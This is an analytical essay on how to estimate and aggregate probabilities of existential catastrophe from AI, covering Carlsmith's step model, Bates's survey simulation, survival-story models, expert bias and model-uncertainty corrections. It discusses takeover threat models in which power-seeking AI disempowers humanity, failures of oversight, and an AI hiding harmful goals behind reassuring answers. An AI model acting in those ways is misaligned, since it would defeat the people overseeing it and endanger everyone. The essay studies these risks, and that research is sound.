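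The other part of the objection is that the model leaves out some routes to disaster. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the whole risk only if each step is necessary. One critic of Carlsmith's list argued that people might build dangerous AI out of curiosity, without strong incentives, and that somebody might try an unsafe design even if safe ones were easy to build. The model counts both cases as safe. If there were three independent routes to disaster with a 5% risk each, a model that covered only one would give 5%, while the total risk would be about 14%.

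*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* suggests that the model's framing may lead people to underestimate the risk. The model lists what would have to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, but one could instead list what humanity would have to achieve to reach a state where catastrophe is very unlikely. If that took six achievements with an 80% chance each, humanity would have only a 26% chance of getting there. The two framings needn't contradict each other, since a world that never becomes fully safe may still avoid disaster for a long time, but they draw attention to different failures.

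*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* tries to fill some of the gaps with a model that estimates several categories of catastrophe separately and then combines them. It estimates that an existential catastrophe is about as likely if humans keep control of AI as if they lose it. If that is roughly right, a chain that covers only loss of control omits a large part of the risk.

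Defenders of step-by-step models reply that people make the opposite mistake when they don't divide a story into steps. Each detail added to an account of an AI takeover makes it more vivid but also less likely, because one more thing must be true. The whole account can never be more probable than its least likely step. In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith accepted that long chains of steps can mislead, but added that leaving a claim undivided can hide how many things it requires.

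Both mistakes are plausible, so it helps to ask the same people to estimate both the steps and the total. One survey did this, and its respondents' direct estimates were about a quarter higher than the product of their averaged steps (23.2% against 18.7%). We can't tell from the survey which figure was closer to the truth, and people may have adjusted one answer to fit the other. But the gap is small compared with the disagreements between people.

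### "Dissolving AI Risk"

The survey comes from Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay posted online under the username Froolow. Bates entered it in a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable fund that put the risk at 15% and invited people to change its mind. The 42 respondents came from online communities interested in AI risk, and 14 of them described themselves as experts, at least marginally. They assumed that somebody invents artificial general intelligence, and then gave a probability for each step in a modified version of Carlsmith's model:

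| Step, assuming the ones above it | All respondents | Self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| AI with the intended goals is much harder to build than AI with the wrong goals that still looks attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AI a task that would be catastrophic for humanity | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AI meets situations that give it the power to cause a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
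| AI permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| **Product of the steps** | **18.7%** | **29.6%** |
| **Direct estimate of the total** | **23.2%** | **39.1%** |

The step averages are geometric means of odds. The third step excludes deliberate misuse, so respondents who worried more about misuse lowered the total. Without that step, the product for all respondents would be about 30%.

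The experts and the whole sample disagree mostly about the fifth step, whether humans could stop a power-seeking AI. If the experts had given 57.0% there, their product would have been about 22%, closing roughly two-thirds of the gap. An advantage of splitting up an estimate is that two people who say 19% and 30% can find out that they mostly disagree about one question, and discuss it.

Bates mainly argues that multiplying averages hides how much the steps vary. The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no signs of alien civilizations. Suppose there is a 50% chance of 10 billion civilizations besides ours and a 50% chance of none. The average is 5 billion, but nobody should be surprised to see none. Bates argues that an average risk of AI catastrophe can mislead in the same way.

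To show this, Bates created 5,000 artificial forecasts. For each one, a computer picked a random respondent's answer separately for each step, then multiplied the answers together. About half of the forecasts were below 3%, while about 5% were 50% or higher. The geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 1.6%, the essay's headline figure.

When the probabilities of the steps are multiplied together, low estimates have a strong effect on the result because high ones can't make up for them. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give 1.3%, and adding a step at 100% leaves the result at 1.3%.

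### What happens when we mix people's answers

Drawing each step's probability from a different person treats the answers as unrelated. But someone who is pessimistic about one step may be pessimistic about the others too, and the method is very sensitive to this, as Bates acknowledges. For example, if one expert gives each of two steps 90% and another gives each 10%, their totals are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Averaging each step first gives 50% for both steps, and a product of 25%.

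Random recombination also gives 25% on average. It produces the two experts' actual totals, 81% and 1%, and two artificial totals of 9%. Each artificial total combines one expert's answer to the first step with the other's answer to the second, and neither expert believes anything like 9%.

If one of the two experts is right about every step and we don't know which, the correct estimate is 41%. The first step has a 50% chance of happening. If it happens, we should trust the pessimist nine times as much as the optimist, so the second step has a probability of 82%, and 50% × 82% is 41%. The 25% estimate would be correct if trusting an expert on one step gave us no reason to trust them on the other. With six steps instead of two, the two estimates are much further apart, at 26.6% and 1.6%.

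Bates looked for this problem in the survey and found only modest correlations between people's answers to different steps. Even so, they mattered. In response to readers, Bates also multiplied each respondent's own six answers, which allows a direct comparison:

| Forecasts | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each respondent's own answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Recombined answers | 9.7% | 1.6% |

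Recombining nearly halves the arithmetic mean, but most of the drop from 17.3% to 1.6% comes from switching to the geometric mean. The geometric mean of the respondents' own totals is already 2.3%, without any simulation. The headline figure also depends on a few very low answers. It rose to about 7% when Bates removed the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each step.

The main dispute about the essay was over which mean the headline should use. Readers made the familiar case for the arithmetic mean, and the simulation's own results support it. If there is a 5% chance that we live in a world where the risk is at least 50%, those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall risk, so it can't be 1.6%.

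Bates still weakly preferred the geometric mean, but argued that the distribution matters more than either average. Suppose a homebuyer hears that houses in a neighborhood have a 10% yearly risk of fire, then learns from a builder that houses wired by one careless electrician have a 50% risk and the rest about 1%. The buyer should find out who wired the house before deciding whether to insure it or sell it. Similarly, Bates wanted funders to spend more on finding out whether the risk from AI is high or low.

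That advice is sensible, but the survey can't show how likely each kind of world is. One respondent might say 50% because survival depends on something like a coin toss in 2040. Another might say 50% because the problem is either almost trivial or almost hopeless, and nobody knows which. Research could greatly reduce the second person's uncertainty but not the first's, yet the data show the same 50% for both. The spread in the simulation measures how much people disagree, not how much the danger varies between possible worlds.

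Bates also concluded that people worried about AI were systematically overestimating the risk because they ignored uncertainty about the steps. This doesn't follow. Someone who thinks a step's probability is equally likely to be 20% or 80% should use 50%. If uncertainty about each step is unrelated to uncertainty about the others, multiplying these averages gives the correct overall probability. If the steps' probabilities tend to be high or low together, the correct overall probability is higher than that product.

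### Counting the ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) asks instead how humanity might survive, and describes four ways. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If extremely powerful AI does arrive, its goals might keep it from destroying us (alignment), or people might reliably detect and disable systems with destructive goals (oversight). AI destroys humanity only if all four fail, so the risk is the product of the four probabilities of failure, each assuming that the earlier protections have failed.

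The result depends heavily on how likely each protection is to work:

| | Barriers | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

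The pessimist gives each protection a 10% chance of working and the strong optimist gives each 90%, but because the chances of failure are multiplied together, the pessimist's estimate of the risk is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues argue that each protection faces serious difficulties. For example, a ban would need the whole world to agree even though every country would have a reason to cheat, and oversight would have to become ever more reliable as AI grew more powerful. They consider the strong optimist's confidence unjustified and conclude that the risk is at least 5%. To keep the risk at or below 5%, someone who gives barriers and bans a combined 80% chance of success would still need to be at least 75% sure that alignment or oversight would succeed.

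A person can reach a low estimate with less than 90% confidence in each protection. Giving each of the four about a 75% chance of working produces roughly the tournament superforecasters' 0.38%. That is confident, but many people would not find it absurd. The comparison also favors the pessimists, because the superforecasters were estimating only extinction by 2100. Cappelen and colleagues consider a period of a few thousand years and also count a drastic fall in population and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices.

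Their model can also make the risk look too small, for the same reason as Carlsmith's. If barriers, bans and alignment have all failed, oversight is probably difficult too. Suppose there is an even chance that each protection works 80% of the time or that each works only 20% of the time. The average is 50%, and multiplying four 50% chances of failure gives a risk of 6.25%. The true risk is 20.6%, nearly all of it from the possibility that every protection is weak.

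In *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, Dung (2025) makes the opposite criticism, that the model overestimates the risk because it may miss ways to survive. For instance, many superhuman AI systems might exist and stop each other from taking over. Similarly, humans haven't destroyed humanity so far, partly because no individual has the power and large groups find it hard to coordinate on such a goal. Adding a fifth category called "anything else" wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody can estimate the chance of scenarios they haven't thought of.

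Dung's solution is to use both kinds of model. A list of ways to survive gives an upper bound on the risk, because it may leave some out. A list of ways to be destroyed gives a lower bound for the same reason. If someone's lower bound is higher than their upper bound, at least one of their estimates must be wrong. A person who accepted Carlsmith's revised figure of more than 10% and also gave each protection a 50% chance would have this problem, provided that both figures referred to the same outcome. But the bounds hold only if the probabilities on each list are right. A person who gives one of Carlsmith's steps 80% when it should be 20% can get a "lower bound" well above the true risk.

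In their response to critics, Cappelen and colleagues agree that their method gives an upper bound, but doubt that the bound is far too high. They compare the method to guessing whether a friend will come to a party by listing the usual reasons for staying away, such as illness or a canceled babysitter. The friend might have some other reason, but probably won't. They are also willing to add competing AI systems as a fifth way to survive. If that had a 20% chance of working after the other four had failed, the moderate optimist's risk would fall from 6.25% to 5%.

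The party comparison assumes what is in dispute. We know why people skip parties because we have seen it many times, but nobody has seen what happens to a civilization when superhuman AI arrives. Cappelen and colleagues also note that their estimates fit well with surveys of AI researchers. This is weak support, since anyone choosing probabilities for the four protections probably knows those surveys and can tell when a total looks too high or low.

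### Risk models for cyberattacks

Models of smaller disasters are easier to check, and researchers have recently begun to build them with more formal methods. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, borrow from fields such as nuclear safety. They calculate the harm from a type of attack by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. They first estimate the risk without AI, then how AI changes each factor.

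Experts first make their estimates alone, then discuss their reasons with a moderator's help, and then answer again. For each factor, they give a most likely value and a range. A computer then draws thousands of random values from these ranges to produce a distribution of total harm. It does this separately for each expert before combining the results, so it does not mix one expert's view of the attackers with another's view of the damage, which Bates's simulation would do.

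*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine types of cyberattack. For one of them, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI would help attackers if it could solve test problems of increasing difficulty. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about the probability that a step in an attack would succeed. Their disagreement grew as the test problems got harder, and they differed widely in how sure they were of their own ranges.

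Part of this difference is arithmetic. If an attack already succeeds 40% of the time, AI can make it at most two and a half times as likely to succeed, but AI could multiply the number of attackers by a hundred. The result still matters for models like Carlsmith's, which consist only of probabilities, because those probabilities depend on unstated quantities. Carlsmith's fourth step is the probability that at least some AI systems will seek power and cause great damage, which depends on how many systems people use and for how long. If each of 10 systems has an independent 0.1% chance of doing so, the probability that at least one does is 1%. With 1,000 systems, it is 63%. Two people could therefore agree on how safe a single system is and still give very different estimates for this step.

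The experts disagreed more about harder problems, which is also a reason to doubt estimates of extinction risk, since these concern AI far more capable than any of those tests can measure. The study also used language models in place of human experts. The models' probability estimates were similar to the experts', but their estimates of the increases in the quantities were usually smaller, with narrower ranges.

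For now, Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. They published the numbers so that other experts can identify the specific factors they disagree with and correct them. Data on real attacks could eventually help with that. The methodology is also meant to cover loss of control over AI, but there are no past cases for checking estimates of the later steps in that scenario.

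## The argument that the averages are too low, and the replies

Some people accept all the survey results and still think the averages understate the danger. Their reason does not depend on any story about how AI might cause a catastrophe. It starts from a general weakness of human judgment:

1. Experts are overconfident, so their probabilities are too close to 0% or 100%.
2. Most experts put the risk of extinction from AI close to 0%.
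3. Correcting their overconfidence therefore raises most of their answers.
4. Averaging cancels errors that differ from person to person, but it leaves an error that most of the group shares.
5. The probability we should hold is therefore higher than the average.

Correcting for overconfidence changes what we should believe, but it adds no new evidence about AI. Similarly, a driver who is 99% sure that the car will start may only be justified in being 95% sure, whatever condition the battery is in. People sometimes state the conclusion as "the true risk is higher than experts think," which goes further than the correction supports.

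The first premise has good support on other subjects, from quiz questions to Cold War politics, but applying it to AI is an extrapolation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that experts have no track record of predicting artificial general intelligence, so their forecasts of it are hard to calibrate. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which collected the judgments of 272 experts, found more disagreement about misaligned AI than about subjects such as cybercrime, where past cases can partly guide an estimate.

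The third premise doesn't say what the corrected estimate should be. The invented forecaster B's 10% forecasts came true 20% of the time, and we can correct them by raising the odds to the power of 0.63, which turns 1 to 9 into 1 to 4. The same rule would turn the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI into 2.9%, and the AI researchers' 5% into 13.5%. But it would also turn the 0.004% risk of extinction from natural causes into 0.17%, about 42 times as high. Nobody should accept that increase, because the original figure can be based on a long natural record.

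The rule fails here because it pulls every estimate toward 50%. That was right for B, since half of B's events happened, but it's wrong for asteroids, and nobody knows the right value for AI.

### Allowing for the chance that the reasoning is wrong

A stronger version of the argument doesn't rely on a claim about psychology. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) makes it about particle accelerators. Some critics feared that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists had studied such dangers and found them negligible. One analysis of an earlier accelerator, the RHIC in New York State, put the yearly risk of a related disaster below two in a billion.

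Ord and colleagues point out that a number like this is the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. To get the overall probability, we also need to consider the case where it isn't:

P(disaster) = P(sound) × p + P(unsound) × q

Here p is the probability of disaster that the argument gives, and q is the probability of disaster if the argument is unsound. In their example, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The reader's overall estimate should be just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the likely explanation would be a mistake in the report, because the chance of catastrophe would be only one in a billion if the report were sound.

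Serious mistakes are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as the top ones. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. The RHIC analysis had around 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, which is more than a million times the risk the analysis reported.

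That analysis did have a gap. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions in space have not destroyed the Earth or the stars we can see. But anyone who asks whether such collisions are dangerous must live on a planet that survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks. The accelerator had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this. When they corrected for it, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year, even lower than the original figure. An unsound argument can have a true conclusion, so finding a flaw doesn't by itself make a disaster likely.

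Now suppose a skeptic's reasoning about AI leads to a risk of 0.1%. There is a 10% chance that the reasoning is unsound, and the risk would then be 5%:

P = 90% × 0.1% + 10% × 5% = 0.09% + 0.5% = 0.59%

The result is nearly six times the skeptic's figure, and about 85% of it comes from the possibility that the skeptic is mistaken. A 10% chance of unsound reasoning also seems low, because arguments about future AI rely on theory that has been tested far less than the theory behind arguments about particle collisions. If the chance were 50%, the result would be 2.55%.

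Under this formula, the smallest estimates are the hardest to defend. Someone who puts the risk at one in a billion, and is 99% sure of their reasoning, also has to believe that the risk would be no more than about one in 10 million if that reasoning were wrong. Otherwise the second term alone would exceed one in a billion. Some participants in the 2022 tournament gave estimates that low or lower, and it is hard to see what could justify them.

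Ord and colleagues also apply the argument to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should believe the report's estimate of one in a billion. The remaining 10% chance that one in a million is right still gives an overall estimate of about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure. So even a reader who strongly doubts the method should be reluctant to accept extremely small probabilities at face value.

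### Why the dispute is about q

The formula moves every estimate toward q. If the chance of unsound reasoning is 10%, it moves the estimate a tenth of the way there:

| Original estimate | q = 0.1% | q = 1% | q = 5% | q = 20% | q = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (superforecasters' median, 2022) | 0.35% | 0.44% | 0.84% | 2.3% | 5.3% |
| 5% (AI researchers' median, 2023) | 4.5% | 4.6% | 5.0% | 6.5% | 9.5% |
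| 16.2% (AI researchers' mean, 2023) | 14.6% | 14.7% | 15.1% | 16.6% | 19.6% |
| 25% (median of the existential risk meeting, 2026) | 22.5% | 22.6% | 23.0% | 24.5% | 27.5% |

Allowing for the chance that the reasoning behind an estimate is wrong raises an average of 5% only if q, the probability of extinction in that case, is above 5%. Ord and colleagues accept this limit. They wrote about arguments that an event is extremely unlikely, where practically any value of q is higher than p, the probability the argument gives. They note that the same reasoning lowers extremely high estimates, and that a small chance of error makes little difference to a moderate one.

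The correction can raise a small estimate much more than it can lower it. With a 10% chance of unsound reasoning, the superforecasters' 0.38% could fall only to 0.34%, but it could rise above 10% if q were 100%. A person who has no idea what q is therefore has more reason to raise a very small estimate than to lower it. The imbalance is much smaller for an estimate of 25%, which could fall to 22.5% or rise to 32.5%.

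Correcting every answer with the same q and then taking the mean gives the same result as correcting the mean. The same is true of the median, because the correction never changes the order of the answers. With a q of 10%, the researchers' median of 5% would rise to 5.5% and their mean of 16.2% would fall to 15.6%, so the same correction would show that the median was too low and the mean too high.

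The value q is the probability you would give if you had to set your own argument aside. One natural choice is the average of other people's estimates, but that doesn't help when the estimate in question is already the average. Another is the historical rate of natural extinctions, which is close to zero but is little evidence about a new technology. A third is 50%, on the grounds that we would know nothing without the argument.

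The answer also depends on whose argument has failed. Skeptics who lose a reason to think the danger is smaller should raise their estimates, while worried people who lose a reason to think it is larger should lower theirs. Doubting everyone's reasoning therefore brings the two sides closer together, but it does not show that their average should rise.

Applying the formula to a forecaster's estimate may also count the same doubt twice. A safety report gives the result of one calculation, but a forecaster's estimate may already include an allowance for error. A forecaster who says 0.38% may have reached 0.05% by reasoning about AI and then added the rest because the reasoning could be wrong. Readers cannot tell from the number alone whether the forecaster has made this adjustment.

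### What the spread of opinion adds

Another version of the argument uses the disagreement between people instead of doubts about any one person's reasoning. Suppose estimates follow a bell curve on the log-odds scale, centered on 4.7%, with a standard deviation of 2 (using natural logarithms). Each standard deviation changes the odds by a factor of about 7.4, so about two-thirds of people give estimates between 0.7% and 27%. The median and the geometric mean of odds are both 4.7%, but the arithmetic mean is about 13%.

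The mean is so much higher because equal steps in log-odds are very unequal in percentage points. Going up one standard deviation adds about 22 points, while going down one removes only 4. This invented curve is fairly close to the real answers, since its middle 90% runs from 0.2% to 57%, compared with 0% to 70% in the survey data Kauk examined.

The 13% is the right number to act on if the curve describes your own uncertainty, meaning you think somebody in the group has the right probability but you cannot tell who. An insurer who covered 1,000 unrelated risks, with true probabilities spread along this curve, should expect about 130 claims, and would run short if it set aside money for only 47 because the typical risk was 4.7%. The same reasoning applies to deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe, because the benefit of prevention depends on the overall probability. But to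 the extent that the spread is only noise in people's answers, the better estimate is closer to 4.7%.

This version also conflicts with the premise that experts are overconfident. Suppose everyone's log-odds are twice as far from the center as they should be. Correcting this cuts the standard deviation from 2 to 1 and the mean from 13% to about 7%, because the worried people's estimates fall by many more percentage points than the skeptics' estimates rise. Overconfidence can therefore make an arithmetic mean too high. The spread is a reason for a higher number only if the highest estimates are not exaggerated.

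Even when the argument holds, it only supports using the mean instead of the median. For the 2023 survey, it could justify quoting 16.2% instead of 5%, but not anything above 16.2%.

### Do experts share reasons to guess too low?

The fourth premise requires most experts to err in the same direction. People who think the averages are too low have suggested several causes, and the evidence for them varies a good deal.

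One reason the averages may be too low is that experts fear sounding alarmist. Rob Bensinger, who surveyed people working on AI safety in 2021, has complained that people in effective altruism understate the risk in public. A writer may say "at least 10%" and leave out the upper figure, because the lower one is easier to defend and is high enough to justify the work. Readers then remember the low number. Carlsmith replied that writers can also choose high numbers to err on the side of caution.

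This may well affect what people publish under their own names. It is less likely to explain the low survey answers, because AI Impacts publishes only anonymized answers, and the AI researchers' median in 2023 was still 5%. Some people may be embarrassed to believe something alarming even in private, but that is much harder to detect. Survey designers could measure part of the effect by telling a random half of respondents that their names will appear next to their answers.

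Professional interest is another suggested cause. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute predicts that companies would push ahead even after an AI disaster, partly for money and partly because of "psychological forces pushing researchers to believe in their research." The same forces could plausibly lower researchers' estimates of the risk.

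But some of the people with the most to gain from AI give high estimates. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have mentioned figures of about 10% to 25% in interviews while continuing to build the technology. Professional interest evidently doesn't always lower estimates, and it might even raise them, because saying that a product could end the world makes it sound powerful. People who earn their living by reducing the risk have a professional interest in high estimates.

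There is slightly more evidence that many experts have given the question little thought. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 experts and found that 63% had either never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. A third were equally unfamiliar with the problem of AI alignment, the most basic idea the survey asked about. The 21% in the survey's summary is the share who said they knew instrumental convergence fairly well or well, not the share who had heard of it.

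Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than humans. Among those less familiar with it, 41% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 15% of those who knew it well. But the link between knowledge and worry was weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief.

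About a tenth of the respondents were AI safety researchers, who knew these ideas well and were far more worried than the rest. They alone could have produced much of the correlation. The most concerned participants were also slightly less familiar with machine learning, so a skeptic could argue that ignorance of how AI works makes people worry too much.

Field also ran a small experiment in which respondents read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three warned about powerful technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterward, but the data were too weak to show that the warnings had any effect. Only 87 people got past this stage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, a few pages of argument did not persuade the skeptics. The AI experts' median also fell during the 2022 tournament,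 which is evidence against the idea that more thought always leads to more worry.

The last suggested cause is that no one has ever seen humanity go extinct, so people may treat it as practically impossible. They may also take comfort from humanity's survival so far, even though, as with the accelerators, nobody could have observed anything else. Most of history also provides no evidence about the risk from AI, because AI did not exist yet.

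The estimates show little sign of being biased downward, though some bias would be reasonable to expect. Tournament participants put the risk of extinction from AI far above the risk from natural causes, although neither has ever happened to our species. The lack of past cases makes estimates unreliable, but it removes the usual check on guesses that are too high as well as those that are too low.

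Even if all four causes lower people's estimates, nobody has measured any of them well enough to say whether the researchers' 5% should become 6% or 30%.

### The case that the high estimates are the overconfident ones

Soares agrees with Carlsmith that there is at least a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, but considers 5% "much too low." Soares gives an 85% chance that advanced AI arrives by 2070, a 95% chance that making it safe is much harder than making it look safe, and a 95% chance of catastrophe if both are true. Multiplying these gives about 77%, which Soares suspects is still too low.

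A commenter replied that nobody yet understands the key ideas well enough to be 95% sure of them. One such idea is that AI systems will tend to acquire goals their developers did not intend. The commenter argued that if a clear conclusion is this hard to reach, we should not be confident of disaster either. Another commenter added that this objection applies only to the scenarios that depend on such goals, and there are others.

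Accounting for model uncertainty lowers Soares's estimate, just as it raises a skeptic's. If his reasoning has a 10% chance of being unsound and q is 5%, his 77% becomes about 70%. If that chance is 50%, it becomes 41%. Soares could answer that q should be much higher than 5%, because humanity will survive only if several difficult things go right. On this view, catastrophe is the default outcome, and optimists are the ones who need a detailed argument.

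In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) puts the burden of proof on those who argue that AI poses an existential risk. One of their main arguments is that AI systems would seek power because power is useful for achieving almost any goal. That doesn't follow, since the systems may have other goals that conflict with seeking power. Money is also useful for many goals, but a person who cares about other people, fairness and the law may still refuse to rob a bank, even with no danger of being caught. The argument needs the much stronger claim that many AI systems would want power badly enough to permanently disempower humanity to get it.

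Thorstad finds the evidence for this claim weak. Researchers have shown that AI systems can learn the wrong goal. In one experiment, a system trained to open chests with keys went on to collect keys and ignore the chests. But many of these examples involve very simple systems, and none comes close to the kind of failure that would threaten humanity. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older language model, whether it would give everyone tumors to find a cure for cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

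That last piece of evidence is also weak. A model's answer to a hypothetical question doesn't show how a far more capable system would behave with real power. As Thorstad acknowledges, a system with harmful goals would have a reason to hide them, so it might give the same reassuring answer.

More importantly, Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments don't establish the strong claim they need, which is different from showing that the claim is false. If an argument for danger fails, we go back to whatever we would have believed without it, which is q again. Thorstad thinks serious concern requires "a correspondingly strong argument," and Soares thinks confidence that we will be safe requires one too.

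Very low estimates are just as vulnerable to errors in reasoning. When asked in 2021, Thorstad put the risk by 2070 at 0.00002%, or one in five million. If there is only a 1% chance that the reasoning behind this figure is wrong, and the risk would then be 5%, the overall risk is 0.05%, which is 2,500 times higher. A critic who rejects the 5% would still have to put the risk if the reasoning is wrong at about one in 50,000 or less to keep the overall risk near one in five million.

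Ignorance alone cannot justify a q of 50%, because the same reasoning gives different answers depending on how we list the possibilities. If we list only "extinction" and "survival", extinction gets 50%. If we list extinction from AI, from nuclear war, from an engineered disease and from an asteroid, and add survival as a fifth possibility, extinction gets 80%. If we instead treat each of the four dangers as a separate question and give each one 50%, the chance of surviving all four is about 6%.

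People who don't know how large the risk is can say so without giving a probability. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, notes that there is little empirical evidence about AI catastrophes and argues that policymakers need not limit themselves to asking for probabilities. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor ask what we would think if they gave an 80% chance that aliens will land on Earth within ten years. We would ask for their evidence, because a probability has no authority of its own, and the same applies to a claim that the risk from AI is 0.001%.

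Skeptics also point out that past predictions of doom have failed. The Large Hadron Collider, for example, has operated for years without destroying the Earth. But a record of failed extinction warnings is less informative than it seems, because if one had come true, nobody would be alive to record it. Survival was also likely even if the collider's critics had a point, since a 1% risk of destroying the world would still have left a 99% chance that we survived.

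Smaller disasters give a fairer record, and experts have both overestimated and underestimated them. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but it reached 15. Ord and colleagues explain that the designers had the right theory, but their model left out the contribution of one type of lithium. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and a fisherman died. Famous cases like this can't show whether warnings or reassurances fail more often, because they are famous for having gone wrong. To find out, somebody would have to collect both warnings and reassurances before knowing how they turned out.

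Finally, a community can be too alarmed as easily as it can be too complacent. People who enter AI safety have usually found the arguments convincing, and they then spend their time with others who did too. Agreement within a group doesn't rule out a shared error. Among the language models that Kauk questioned, the newer ones gave more similar answers than the older ones, but 18% of all the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Some of the agreement may therefore come from repeating published estimates, which people can do too.

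Disagreement from outside the group therefore deserves some weight. Scott Alexander, who had put the risk of extinction from AI at 33%, asked in *The Extinction Tournament* whether the tournament's much lower results should change his estimate. If he gave equal weight to 33% and the superforecasters' 0.38%, he would arrive at about 17%. A superforecaster who did the same would reach the same figure, but only by multiplying their estimate by more than 40.

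### Which averages the argument would raise

How well the argument works depends on whose average it is supposed to correct:

| | Superforecasters (2022) | AI researchers (2024) | Existential risk meeting (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.38% | 10% | 25% |
| Are most answers near zero? | Yes | No, about half are 10% or higher | No |
| Is there a likely shared error? | Yes, in either direction | Unclear | Yes, probably upward |
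| The median should rise if q is above | 0.38% | 10% | 25% |

The argument is strongest for the superforecasters, because their median is so low that even a small chance of unsound reasoning could raise it a lot. Nobody has shown that they are overconfident about extinction. A reasonable q is the AI experts' median of 3%, because they answered the same question in the same tournament and were about as accurate on the short-range questions. With a 10% chance of unsound reasoning, the superforecasters' 0.38% becomes 0.64%, and with a 50% chance it becomes 1.7%. That is a large increase for a government deciding whether to act, but the result is still far below the estimates of people who work on AI safety. If the superforecasters had already allowed for their own mistakes, the increase should be smaller.

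The second premise is no longer true for the AI researchers, and a q of 5% would lower their 2024 median. To raise the median, someone would have to argue that the risk would be above 10% even if the researchers' reasons were worthless, and there is too little evidence about shared causes to settle that. The argument may justify correcting the researchers who answered 0%, but raising a few zeros to 1% would not change the median.

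The argument has the opposite implication when applied to the people at the 2026 meeting. They are a selected group with many shared sources, and most of their answers are far from zero. If they are overconfident, their estimates should probably be lower, unless catastrophe is the default outcome, as Soares believes.

Someone who doubts all three groups equally should move all three medians. With a 50% chance of unsound reasoning and a q of 5%, the medians become 2.7%, 7.5% and 15%. The highest is less than six times the lowest, compared with 66 times before. Some of the remaining gap exists because the three groups answered questions about different outcomes.

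## What a crowd average of extinction risk can mean

Whether an average is too high or too low depends partly on what it is meant to convey. "Experts say there is a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction" could be a description of what experts think, a claim about how often such forecasts come true, advice about what everyone else should believe, or evidence to weigh along with one's own.

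A crowd average of 5% can be read as a frequency, meaning that about one in twenty of the events this group puts at 5% will happen. This is true only if the group is well calibrated, which nobody can check for extinction.

A crowd average is useful as advice only if the experts know more about the question than the reader does. Roussos (2020), in *Policymaking under scientific uncertainty*, imagines an official named Ade who has to plan London's flood defenses for the next fifty years. Ade asks ten experts whether the Thames will rise by more than 50 centimeters, and their answers range from unlikely to very likely. He can't tell who is right, but he can be confident that they understand rivers better than he does. AI researchers understand AI systems better than most people, but the risk of extinction also depends on other things. In the Expert Survey, the median estimate among researchers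 who had barely thought about the subject was the same as among everyone else. Someone with no view of their own might reasonably start from 5%, but should not be very confident in it.

Pushing the experts to agree would not make their estimate much more trustworthy. In the Delphi method, which Roussos describes, experts answer a questionnaire, see the median and the middle half of the answers, and have to defend any answer outside that range before the next round. One criticism is that participants often defer to the most prominent experts instead of following the strongest arguments.

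Reading "5%" as a description of opinion requires much less. The respondents have to resemble the group they represent and understand the question in the same way, and the statistic has to suit the purpose. The Expert Survey meets these conditions fairly well, although its response rate was low and its question combined extinction with disempowerment.

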